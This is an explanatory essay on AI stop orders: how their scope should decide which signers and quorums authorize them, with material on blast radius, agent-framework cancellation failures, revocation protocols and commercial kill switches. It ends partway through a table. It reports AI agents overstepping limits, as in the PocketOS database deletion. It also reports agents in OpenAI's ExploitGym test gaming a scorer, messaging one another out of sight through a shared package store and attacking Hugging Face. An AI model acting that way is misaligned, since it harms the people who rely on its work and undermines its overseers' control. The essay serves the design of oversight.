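# How the scope of an AI stop order should determine who must authorize it

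## Stop orders, scopes and quorums

A stop order is an instruction to halt an AI system or part of its operation. It can come from an engineer at the company that runs the system, a customer or a government, and it can apply to a single conversation or to every copy of a model. It seems sensible to let one engineer on night duty end a conversation, but to require several senior people to agree before anyone withdraws the whole model. It is harder to decide how many people must agree and what the system should keep doing while they decide.

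On 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. (An agent, unlike a plain chatbot, can act for its user by running code, using login keys and calling outside services.) The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It deleted the database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider, Railway. Some rental firms could then find no record of the people arriving to collect their cars, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been given a task in a staging environment, a separate copy of the system used for testing. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked what had happened, the model generated text that attributed the deletion to a guess that the call would affect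 only staging, which Jacobs quotes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

Nobody could have halted that deletion partway, but suppose the agent had carried on and somebody had noticed. The smallest useful order would end that one session, the single run of work that included the deletion. If the cause is how PocketOS set up the agent, the next session will go wrong too, so the order has to cover all the agent's sessions. If other agents at PocketOS carry the same faulty access token, the order has to halt everything the customer runs. If the AI company has sent a bad software update to its European data centres, the order has to cover that region. If the model itself tends to guess at destructive commands, only withdrawing Claude Opus 4.6 everywhere removes the danger. Each wider order addresses a cause that a narrower one would miss, but it also cuts off more people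 who had no part in the trouble.

### Scope and blast radius

The scope of a stop order is the set of things it names, such as one session, one customer or all deployments of the model. Its blast radius is its effect on people and systems, which can be much larger or smaller than the scope suggests.

A stop order can affect far more people than its scope covers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of the power to halt machines, describes a June 2026 case in which the U.S. Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order did not cover American users, but Anthropic had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Fable 5 did not return worldwide until 1 July.

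Several agents often share one runtime, the software environment that executes them, and this can also widen a stop. According to MuleSoft, a Salesforce business, an operator on most platforms who wants to halt one misbehaving agent has to shut down the whole runtime, which takes the healthy agents offline too. MuleSoft sells a remedy for this problem, so it may overstate how common it is, but the mechanism is plausible.

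An agent may also hand parts of its work to sub-agents, which act on credentials derived from its own. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a contractual "kill switch" under which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly, so an order naming one agent also disables its sub-agents. If shutting down the agent would cause significant loss, the scheme narrows what the agent may do instead of revoking all its authority.

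A stop order can also stop less than its wording suggests. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) defines shutdown relative to an "authorization root", the source of an agent's permissions. Once the shutdown is complete, nobody can commit a new action under that root. However, processes may still be running, and work under a different root may continue. An outside service may also carry out an action it accepted before it put up its own barrier, such as a payment the agent ordered from a bank a second earlier.

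Anyone can read a stop order's scope in its text, but someone has to estimate its blast radius, probably in a hurry and without a full list of who depends on the system. A rule that bases the required signatures on scope is therefore easy to apply, but it will sometimes send an order to the wrong people.

### Signers, quorums and tiers

A signer is a person or institution whose approval counts towards authorizing a stop order. An official who is asked for an opinion is an adviser rather than a signer if the order can go ahead over his objection and his agreement brings it no closer to taking effect.

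A k-of-n quorum requires approval from k of n eligible signers. Under a 3-of-5 quorum, a stop order takes effect as soon as any three of the five signers approve it. A 1-of-5 quorum lets any one of them act alone.

Signers usually approve with a key or token that the system can check. A scoped credential can authorize stops only within a stated scope, so an engineer's token might end sessions but have no effect on a customer's account. The system that checks the token has to enforce that limit. In the PocketOS case, the agent found an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions across Railway's infrastructure, as Techzine reported in *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*. That token authorized deletions rather than stops, but a stop token with the same defect would let anyone authorized to end one session halt a whole company's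 service.

A tier is a band of stop orders that share an authorization rule. The ladder below has five rungs and four tiers. It is an example, not a standard, and its numbers serve only to illustrate the terms.

| Rung | What the order halts | Tier | Possible signers | Quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session | One run of work by one agent | 1 | On-call engineers | 1-of-6 |
| Agent | One agent in all its sessions | 1 | On-call engineers | 1-of-6 |
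| Customer | Everything one customer runs on the service | 2 | Incident leads and security staff | 2-of-5 |
| Region | The service for all customers in one region | 3 | Regional heads of operations, security and legal affairs, with their deputies | 3-of-6 |
| Model | Every copy of the model that the company serves | 4 | Senior executives, heads of safety and security, and signers from outside the company | 5-of-9 |

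Session and agent orders share a tier here on the assumption that both are easy to reverse, but that assumption can be wrong. If PocketOS had put a single agent in charge of live bookings for all its rental firms, stopping that agent would strand travellers at the counter, while stopping another customer's entire account might interrupt only a few experiments. A designer who knows about such an agent can move it up a tier in advance, but the ladder will require too few signatures for any that nobody has thought about.

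A stop order with a wider scope needs different kinds of signers, as well as more of them. An on-call engineer can probably tell from the logs whether one session has gone wrong. Deciding whether a fault justifies cutting off a region also requires knowledge of hospitals, contracts and local law, which adding more engineers would not provide.

### Wrongful stops and late stops

A wrongful stop is one that should not have happened, whether it results from error, stolen credentials or abuse of office. A late stop is a justified one that comes after the harm it should have prevented, or never comes. Stricter authorization requirements make wrongful stops harder but late stops more likely.

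For a k-of-n quorum, simple counting shows how tightly the two are linked. To force a stop that should not happen, an attacker has to fool, pressure or rob k signers. To block a stop that should happen, it is enough that n − k + 1 signers refuse or fail to pick up the phone. With five signers:

- under 1-of-5, one stolen key can halt the system, and only the silence of all five signers can keep it running;
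- under 3-of-5, forcing a stop takes three signers and blocking one also takes three;
- under 5-of-5, a thief needs every key, but a single signer on a long flight can block the stop.

If a stop order needs k of n signatures, k stolen keys are enough to issue a wrongful stop, and n − k + 1 unanswered calls are enough to delay a needed one. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so in a group of fixed size, requiring one more signature increases protection against a wrongful stop by one and reduces protection against a late stop by one. Only a larger group can raise both, but it has more keys to guard and more people to train. This calculation treats signers as interchangeable and leaves out the likelihood of a theft or an unanswered call, which a designer would need to know before choosing k.

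Both failures have happened to AI systems. Perez cites an agent that obeyed a stranger who posed as its owner just by copying the owner's display name. The agent deleted its files, handed over its administrator rights and shut itself down. The order had no valid signer. The agent never checked who was speaking, so someone would have had to build that check before a larger quorum could help.

On late stops, Perez had two language models from different laboratories independently classify some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening. Where a stop had been possible, the obstacle for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional, in that somebody had a practical means of intervening but no one had clear authority to use it.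 For physical harms and agentic systems, the obstacle was mostly a lack of technical capacity. Late and absent stops may be the main problem, but these figures cannot settle whether they are more common than mistaken stops, because a database of harms that AI systems caused would contain few cases in which someone halted a system that was working properly.

A low quorum does not guarantee a prompt stop either. An escalator's stop button has a quorum of one, since anyone present may press it without asking. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Somerville, Massachusetts, station, and his shirt tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts, riders walked past for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and the man died ten days later.

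People who run AI systems have reasons to hesitate before stopping them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that companies have incentives not to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and hurts them competitively. In the same article, Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI points out that people may have to decide before they have all the information. A signer who is unsure and expects blame for an outage will tend to wait. Requiring a quorum creates more chances for delay, though it might also spread the blame and make each signer a little more willing to act.

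Making a stop the default can prevent delays when responders hesitate. OpenAI rewrote its response procedure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Automated monitoring now alerts staff to dangerous-looking behaviour, and the responders must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The rule presumably causes more wrongful stops, which a company can tolerate more easily in an internal test than in a service that customers rely on.

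How much a quorum's delay matters depends on how fast the harm unfolds. OpenAI told Axios that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If the company's after-the-fact estimate is roughly right, there would have been time to collect almost any number of signatures. At PocketOS there were nine seconds, and even a quorum of one would have been too slow. For harms that fast, protection has to be in place beforehand, such as a cloud service that refuses to delete a live database without confirmation.

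### Why the question became practical in 2026

Companies have begun to sell stop controls with more than one setting. MuleSoft's "Agent Kill Switch", for example, lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a tenant (one organization's entire account). A wider stop does not necessarily require more approvers, however. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents* describes a procedure in which one user with the right permissions reviews a flagged agent and confirms its quarantine, with no second approver. Okta, which sells identity-management software, likewise has an administrator trigger its kill switch for agents by hand. Few published AI systems vary the required approvers with the scope of the stop, so most of the experience with such quorums has to come from other fields.

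Lawmakers took up the subject in the same year. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order anything from the suspension of one account to a full shutdown. It was still in committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). In California, a panel of experts recommended that state officials be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The British government rejected a kill-switch amendment to its cyber-security bill. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, supports the rejection, arguing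 that halting every system in an organization to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. This is an argument against having only the widest stop available, and it is much weaker when narrower stops also exist and the widest one requires a quorum that rarely agrees to use it.

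## What each scope stops in a running AI service

An agent has at least two parts, usually running on different companies' machines: a language model that produces text, and a separate program that carries out the instructions in that text using whatever login keys it has. As Perez explains, a model asked to send an email only outputs a request. The program with access to the account then executes the request and sends the email. Shutting down either part therefore leaves the other running, so the model can still serve its other users after the program is stopped.

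Perez lists six sites at which somebody can halt a running agentic system:

| Site | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends the generation of new output | Instructions the model has already issued | The model's provider |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Cuts the program off from a tool | The program, which may retry, use another tool or find another route | The deployer (the company that put the agent to work) |
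| The program's server | Shuts down the program | The model, for everyone else who calls it; the program can also start again elsewhere | The deployer or a cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Stops the model from answering requests | The program, with the tool calls it has already made | The model's provider |
| The computing hardware | Withholds access to processors | Chips already in use, since export controls govern buying chips and not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
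| The power supply | Cuts the electricity | Effects on outside systems; the cut may also corrupt the logs | A utility or data centre |

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face pointed to a site that the list omits. According to Perez, OpenAI's agents had communicated through a shared repository of software components, which they were meant to read but not modify. Closing that channel would have cut the agents off from one another without shutting any of them down.

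Suppose a car-rental firm's booking agent starts refunding customers by mistake, and the model's provider cuts off the agent's access to the model. The agent's program may still hold forty refund instructions that the model has already written, and it can carry them out without the model. If the firm shuts down the program's server instead, the payment company will still process the refund requests it has already received, and an automatic restart may bring the program back on another machine. To stop the refunds, someone has to act on both the program and its connection to the payment company, and a signer at the model's provider controls neither. None of these halts recovers money that has already reached a customer.

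### From one request to every copy of a model

A stop order normally specifies a session or a customer rather than a site, so somebody has to turn it into actions at one or more sites. How they do this depends mostly on the ordinary design of cloud services. Records of AI systems being stopped seldom include enough technical detail to check how it was done.

The smallest thing an order can stop is a request, a single call from the program to the model or to a tool. A gateway, the software that passes calls along, can drop the request or discard the answer. The deployer often runs the gateway, but the model's provider can also refuse the call. The session continues, and many programs retry failed calls, so stopping one request may achieve very little. It rarely affects anyone outside the session.

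Ending a session can be hard for the model's provider because the session may exist only in the deployer's program. Many model services keep no memory between calls, so the program sends the whole conversation again each time. The provider receives a stream of requests under one customer's key and cannot tell which belong to the same session unless the program labels them. In such a service, the deployer controls the session. Ending it prevents the program from planning further steps, but a tool call may still be under way, and any job the agent has already scheduled will still run. The stop may also interrupt a task partway through. For example, if the agent was changing a traveller's car booking, the traveller could lose the old car before the agent has reserved the new one.

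To stop an agent, the deployer has to end all its current sessions and prevent new ones. Deployers usually do this by disabling the agent's identity, the record it uses to obtain login tokens. This works only if the agent has its own identity, because revoking a key that two agents share stops both. Everyone in the middle of a session loses it, including people whose sessions were going well.

A customer account is the narrowest scope that the model's provider can reliably control by itself, because the provider issues the account's keys and can refuse every request that uses them. Refusing those requests cuts off the model for all the customer's agents, including those working properly, and for the customer's own customers. The agents' programs keep running on the customer's servers. They can finish the instructions they already have, and they can switch to a competitor's model if the customer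 has set one up as a backup. A customer that also buys the same model through a cloud company may have a second account that the order does not reach.

Providers need a gateway for these narrower stops because customers share servers. A model server holds a copy of the model in memory and answers many customers at once, often computing several of their answers in the same batch. Shutting down the machine serving a rogue agent would interrupt other customers, and the agent's next request would go to another machine. The provider has to block the agent earlier, at the gateway, where each request still carries a key or label that shows whose it is.

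A stop order for a region must specify whether it covers the machines there or the users there. Cloud services commonly reroute traffic when a data centre fails. If a provider switches off its European servers, the rerouting system may treat the shutdown as a failure and send European users to servers in America. The provider wants this if the European servers have received a faulty update. But if the danger lies in how people in Europe are using the model, the stop achieves nothing, and the provider needs to block requests by the user's location or account instead. Rerouting may also move personal data out of the region, which some contracts forbid.

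A regional stop can overload other regions that take over its traffic. Suppose three regions of equal size each run at 60% of capacity. If one stops and the other two split its traffic equally, each runs at 90%. If all three started at 70%, the remaining two would each need 105% of their capacity, and users on other continents would see delays or failures. This example is hypothetical, not evidence from an AI outage, but it shows that an order that names only Europe could need the agreement of someone who knows how much spare capacity America has.

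To stop a model altogether, the provider has to withdraw it from its own servers in every region and have any cloud companies that host it do the same. If outsiders have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the provider cannot stop their copies. Everyone who relies on the hosted model loses it, but the agents built on it do not necessarily stop. Some programs switch to an older model when the preferred one fails, so an agent may continue its task with a model that nobody has tested for that task. If the fault lies in the agent's instructions rather than in the model, the faulty agent could keep running after a worldwide withdrawal.

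### Actions that continue after a stop

Even a session stop can fail inside a single company's software. Developers often build an agent on a framework, a ready-made library that runs the agent's steps, calls its tools and offers controls such as "pause for approval" and "cancel". In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether those controls do what their names suggest in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

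For each control, Khan wrote the smallest workflow that could expose a failure and defined in advance what would count as one. Khan replaced the language model with ordinary functions, so any failure had to come from the framework and not from a model's unpredictable choices. Each tool wrote a line in a log at the point where a real action would have become irrevocable, so Khan could check whether anything had happened after the pause, cancellation or deadline.

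| Framework | During a pause for approval, did a parallel action go ahead? | Did an action take effect after cancellation? | Did an action take effect after a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | Yes |
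| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | Yes, if the tool ran on a separate thread | No; it refuses to set a timeout on tools that it cannot interrupt |
| CrewAI | It has no approval step before an action | Yes | Yes, and the caller receives the timeout error only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes, even without a separate thread | Yes |

The cancellations failed because the framework had handed a tool to a separate thread (a line of execution that proceeds independently). When an operator cancels a run, the framework reports that the run is over, but that tool keeps running until it finishes. Three of the Python frameworks stopped cleanly when the tool ran without a separate thread. Whether "cancel" works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote one tool, which a signer can't see from a dashboard.

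The pause failures matter for quorums because an operator may want to pause the agent while waiting for signatures. In all five frameworks with an approval step, the pause stopped only the branch that requested approval. Actions running in parallel went ahead, and a later rejection could not undo them. In one demonstration on LangGraph, a tool sent a real message to a local web address 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection arrived. A faster rejection would not have stopped the message, because it went out in the same step that requested approval.

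Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph to test which actions still take effect while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request did. None of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same path did, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. A developer can therefore avoid this fault, at least in LangGraph, by placing a refund directly after its approval step.

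Khan next tested four real language models on three tasks, with 300 runs per model, and put the approval request and the consequential action on parallel branches. The action took effect during the pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs, or about 18%. This happened in 133 runs for GPT-4o, 56 for Llama 3.3 70B, 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none for DeepSeek. The counts differed because some models proposed the consequential call and a harmless one together more often than others. Whenever a model did so, the framework let the action through.

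The 18% probably overstates the everyday rate, because Khan chose these three tasks out of ten for their tendency to provoke the parallel plan. In the 71 relevant batches from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark that Khan did not write, the models never combined a harmless lookup with a call that needed approval. But GPT-4o put two consequential calls together in 9 of its 52 batches, and the frameworks offer no protection in that case. Khan also found 13 direct reports of stop-related failures in the public issue trackers of three projects. In one, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after its user had cancelled it. None of the reports described a parallel action taking effect while an approval was pending, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's experiments.

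Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a separate program that every outside action must pass through. A 22-line Python wrapper around each tool checks with SoundGate before the tool does anything irrevocable. SoundGate holds an action that awaits approval and blocks it permanently if the approver rejects it. It also blocks repeats of actions it has already released. Once an operator cancels a run, it blocks everything the run submits later, including requests from a leftover thread. With SoundGate in place, none of the same 1,200 runs produced an action during the pause. In twenty further customer-service episodes, it approved all twenty legitimate changes, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

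SoundGate does not fix the fault in the framework. A leftover thread may keep computing, but its request for permission fails. SoundGate covers only tools wrapped to request permission, so a developer who forgets to wrap one leaves a way around it. Khan addressed this by having the operating system block every network connection except the one to SoundGate, so a forgotten tool fails visibly instead of acting unseen. SoundGate cannot recall a payment it has already released. Khan designed both the remedy and the tests, so an independent trial would be more useful than repeating the same tests.

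SoundGate keeps its records by run, so it can stop one run without disturbing another. To stop an agent, an operator would presumably have to cancel each of its runs and block new ones, and to stop a customer, the operator would need a list of all that customer's runs. SoundGate makes a session stop more dependable, but somebody still has to build the wider scopes on top of it.

### Work that an agent has delegated

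A gate is easiest to install where one company controls all the tools. But agents also hand work to other companies' services, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) or Agent2Agent (A2A), which connect agents to tools and to one another. Cancellation is cooperative in both protocols, according to *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. A confirmation shows only that the remote service has accepted the request or tried to carry it out, and the work may still be running.

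Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang illustrate the problem with a remote worker, a piece of software that does jobs for two authorization roots, A and B. Under A's authority, an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. A's operator then decides to stop the work, receives a successful cancellation response, revokes the token that started the work and sees the local process exit. The worker can still pick up the message, which the queue has already accepted, and turn the reservation into a completed transaction, even though all three signs suggest that A's work has ended.

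Killing the worker would prevent this, but it would also halt the valid work that the worker does for B. Leaving the worker alone creates the opposite problem, since A's authority may go on producing effects through it. The operator of A needs a stop that removes A's authority from the worker and leaves B's intact, which Zhu and Wang call root-scoped quiescence. Their protocol has seven steps:

1. A central ledger retires A's current authority. From then on, nobody can issue, delegate or enlarge any permission under it, although work that A authorized earlier may still reach an outside service.
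2. The system finds everything that currently relies on A. A job that could run on B's authority alone may continue, but only after a formal switch to B that keeps the same remaining operation and adds no new powers. A job that needs both A and B cannot switch.
3. Each outside service installs a barrier and rejects any later action under A's old authority. It issues a receipt for each relevant action that it accepted before the barrier went up.
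4. The system accounts individually for every message in transit. Each one needs a matching record of acceptance, rejection or expiry. Without this step, two services could both correctly report that they had no work left while a message was travelling between them.
5. Each service signs a report of its barrier, its remaining work and its messages.
6. A combiner checks that the reports cover every registered service and concern the same stop, then works out a verdict.
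7. If the verdict is positive, the system issues a certificate. A repeated request returns the same certificate, while a change to the list of services requires a new stop.

There are three possible verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the evidence is complete and A's old authority can produce no new effect at any registered service. "Not quiescent" means that someone has found specific live work or an unaccounted message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory, for instance because a service has not replied. The protocol never treats a missing reply as proof of quiescence, however long the wait, though a company might be tempted to do so when only one small supplier has yet to reply.

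Zhu and Wang tested the protocol in 17 scenarios, and each had the outcome they had registered. To compare weaker and stronger stops, they had the controller try to stop an action after a worker confirmed scheduling it. The late action went through when the controller only cancelled it. It also went through when the controller retired A's authority without setting a barrier at the receiving end. When the controller retired A's authority and set the barrier, the receiving end rejected the same kind of action. The rejection also held after a restart, and against a process that had opened the ledger before A's authority was retired. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 17 scenarios. It rejected all 44 records whose meaning the researchers had changed, even though they had recalculated the digital fingerprints to make the records look intact.

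These results support the protocol's logic more than its practicality. The tests used a ledger stored in a file and harmless records in place of real actions, and they involved no network, cloud service or payment company. The guarantee covers only services on the registered list, and it assumes that those services report honestly and enforce their barriers. A service that offers no way to inspect or block its remaining work can never contribute to a positive verdict. A certificate does not reverse anything that happened before a barrier went up. An operator today would often have to accept a verdict of "indeterminate", since the protocol requires barriers and signed reports from outside companies, which may have little reason to build them.

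If the system records which authority each job on the shared worker relies on, A's signers can stop A's work by themselves. Without such records, the only effective way to stop A's work is to shut down the worker, which takes a service away from B's owner, who may have had no say in the order. An order that seems to concern only one customer then needs a signer who can speak for the other.

### What two commercial kill switches isolate

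MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch has four scopes (request, session, agent and tenant), and the company reserves the tenant scope for emergencies. A "hard stop" cuts traffic immediately. The company says that once an operator quarantines an agent, every MuleSoft model proxy (a gateway between agents and models) refuses the agent's traffic, and neighbouring agents reject its requests. It says this also blocks alternative routes, cached instructions and automatic retries.

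In Perez's terms, these controls act mainly on the agent's connections. The announcement does not describe shutting down the server that runs the agent's program. An agent that has its own database password and connects without going through MuleSoft's software could presumably keep using the database. Customers who want to rely on the switch should find out which of their agents have such connections.

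MuleSoft also says that a single "Restore" command returns a stopped agent to exactly the state it was in before, so that a false alarm causes a few seconds of downtime. That may be true of the agent, but a reservation may have expired during the stop, or a customer may have gone elsewhere. The claim is most plausible for short stops of agents that do nothing urgent.

Okta's switch works on the agent's identity rather than its traffic. Okta's support article tells administrators to manually disable the agent's record, the application linked to it, and the associated authorization server, which issues its tokens. Once all three are disabled, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them separately. An agent whose token has an hour left could therefore keep working for most of that hour after an administrator believes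 it has stopped.

Disabling the authorization server could also make the stop wider than intended, because it would probably cut off any other agents or applications that get their tokens from the same server. An administrator who notices this may skip the third step, making the stop narrower than the procedure requires. Okta advises customers who need a quick response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It says automatic triggers are planned but not yet available.

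Neither MuleSoft's announcement nor Okta's support article describes any requirement for different approvers at different scopes. MuleSoft says that its product keeps a tamper-evident record of who intervened, at what scope, when and with what effect. A customer could use this record to discover that a junior engineer had stopped an entire tenant, but the record would not make the engineer get a second approval first. Okta's article mentions only administrators and describes stopping only a single agent. A customer could add its own rule, for example by giving fewer people permission to stop a tenant.

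Writing such a rule would be much easier than making sure the system can isolate each scope in it. A signer can authorize only a scope that the system can isolate. If two agents share a key, an order to stop one in practice stops both, so it should go to people with authority over both. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Fable 5, which it could not withdraw from foreign nationals alone.

A designer should therefore test each stop before deciding who may authorize it. MuleSoft advises customers to rehearse a stop and a restore on an agent that is not in live use. A good rehearsal would also record which other services went down and which actions still got through. If a "session" stop takes an entire customer offline, it belongs in the customer tier until engineers fix it. Otherwise the engineer on night duty could take a customer offline, a power the company meant to reserve for two people.

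## Measuring the harm of a stop and the harm of delay

The example ladder requires two signers to stop a customer and five to withdraw a model, because a wider stop usually cuts off more people. But the number of customers is a poor measure of the harm a stop does, because a student who uses a chatbot for essays counts as one customer, and so does a hospital. The number of sessions is no better, since a program that opens a new session for every question can open thousands in a morning, while an agent that has managed the same warehouse for a month may have only one.

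A designer deciding how many signatures a stop needs has to estimate what people would lose if the stop were a mistake and what they would lose if it came too late.

### What makes a stop costly

The harm a stop does depends on what people use the service for. People may die if an agent that dispatches ambulances stops, whereas they can choose their own films without an agent that recommends them.

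A good fallback can prevent most of the harm from a stop. In July 2026 Hugging Face was investigating a break-in and sent the attacker's commands to commercial AI models for analysis. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the providers' safety filters blocked these requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Each block stopped only one request, the narrowest possible scope, but the blocks came during an emergency and would have done far more harm if Hugging Face had had no other model to use. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines. Hugging Face says it then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days.

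A fallback helps only if it works when the stop takes effect. Pharmacists who have not checked drug orders by hand in two years will be slow at it, and a backup agent that uses the same model will stop along with the first.

The harm of a stop also depends on how long it lasts, and it seldom rises steadily. A hospital may suffer almost no harm in the first ten minutes and a great deal in the third hour, once the backlog exceeds what its staff can handle. The people who sign a stop order often can't know how long it will last, because that depends on what has to happen before the service returns. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks, and Perez notes that it returned only after the company had trained a new filter to counter the demonstrated way around its safeguards.

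Some work can resume where it left off. An agent stopped while translating a report can continue from page 40, but one stopped halfway through moving a patient's records may leave them split between two systems. The halt itself can also cause harm that even an immediate restart does not undo. As Perez points out, an escalator that stops without warning can injure its riders.

Finally, a stop can affect people who have never used the service. If a hospital turns ambulances away, the hospital across town gets busier. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider this kind of disruption to critical infrastructure before a full shutdown.

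A stop in another industry shows how these factors combine. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended service to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, days after the European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara. Reuters reported that employees lost access to their Outlook email and Teams, Microsoft's messaging service. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored service about a week after suspending it.

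This stop affected only one customer, but Nayara's refinery can process about 400,000 barrels of oil a day, roughly 8% of India's refining capacity, and the company supplies more than 6,000 filling stations. The potential harm was large. The actual harm seems to have been much smaller, since reports described lost email and messages rather than a closed refinery. Nayara moved its email to an Indian provider, Rediff, but this replaced only part of what it had lost, because Nayara said it could not reach its own data either. Many people depended on Nayara for fuel, but Nayara depended less on Outlook to supply it. If Microsoft had been running an agent that scheduled Nayara's tankers, the same order against the same customer could have left filling stations without fuel.

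The other stop covered a region. In *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (2025), Reuters reported that in September 2022 Elon Musk told an engineer to cut Starlink coverage in parts of Ukraine, including areas around Kherson. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, called the report inaccurate. According to Reuters, at least a hundred terminals went offline, drones lost their connections, artillery units struggled to aim, and an attempt to encircle Russian troops at Beryslav failed.

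A hundred terminals is a tiny number for a company with customers across the world, but soldiers in the middle of an attack had few alternatives. Restoring the signal could not rescue the attack, because the Russian troops had time to move. Ukraine later retook the town. If the account is right, one man made a decision that affected a battle, and a rule based on the number of terminals would have treated that decision as minor.

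### Two quantities, C and D

Call the cost of a wrongful stop C. For a stop of a given length, a rough estimate is:

C = (people who need the service × share without a fallback × loss per person) + cost of restarting + harm elsewhere

Call the expected cost of failing to stop in time D:

D = p × H

Here p is the chance that the emergency is real, and H is the harm that a timely stop would prevent. If an alarm has a 5% chance of being right and the emergency would cause $2 million of preventable harm, D is $100,000. H excludes harm that has already happened, so once the PocketOS database was gone, H was close to zero unless the agent was about to cause more harm.

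Suppose a hospital uses one account for an agent that checks drug orders, while 200,000 casual users have accounts for a chatbot that suggests recipes. An AI company is considering stopping either the agent or the chatbot for two hours. All the figures below are invented.

| | Hospital (1 account) | Casual users (200,000 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| People who need the service in those two hours | 300 patients | 20,000 users |
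| Of these, people without a working fallback | 100 | 10,000 |
| Loss per person from delay | $200 | $0.50 |
| Total loss from delay | $20,000 | $5,000 |
| Cost of restarting | $3,000 to reconcile drug orders | $0 |
| Harm elsewhere | $10,000 for diverted ambulances | $0 |
| Expected cost of a serious medical error | $10,000 (1% chance of $1 million) | $0 |
| **C** | **$43,000** | **$5,000** |

Stopping the hospital's one account does more than eight times as much harm as stopping all 200,000 casual accounts. Basing the tiers on C instead of the number of accounts would move the hospital from the lower tier to the higher one.

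The ranking could also reverse if the hospital's pharmacists could check all 300 patients' orders by hand, without delay, error or diverted ambulances. Only the $3,000 restart cost would then remain, which is less than the cost for the casual users. If the hospital later dismissed its night pharmacists, C would rise sharply again, and the AI company probably wouldn't find out. The company could ask customers to report their fallbacks, but a short planned outage would give better evidence, because customers who want to be hard to cut off have a reason to exaggerate their dependence.

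The hospital's account can also have a high D. If there is a 5% chance that the agent is approving dangerous doses, and a prompt stop would then prevent $2 million of harm, D is $100,000, more than twice C. A high C is a reason to involve people who understand the consequences of a stop, but not to wait long for them when D is also high. The pharmacist in charge that night might understand the consequences and be able to respond quickly. The number of signers also depends on how often signers make mistakes or fail to answer, so it requires a further calculation.

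D is easier to abuse than C, because p and H can both be guesses. One of Reuters' sources linked the Starlink order to Musk's fear that Ukrainian advances could provoke Russian nuclear retaliation. Even a tiny chance of nuclear war makes D enormous, so a person allowed to choose both numbers alone can justify almost any stop. A designer should have someone else estimate at least one of them.

### Who stopped the Hugging Face intrusion

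OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in that Hugging Face was investigating. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, environments that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet and from one another, but they could install software through Artifactory, a shared package store inside OpenAI.

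Some of the 898 tasks appear to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory. The research organisation METR, together with Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

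Put together, the accounts from OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face give this sequence of stops, with times in UTC:

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Nothing; they advised that stopping the test run was not required | The agents kept administrator access to Artifactory |
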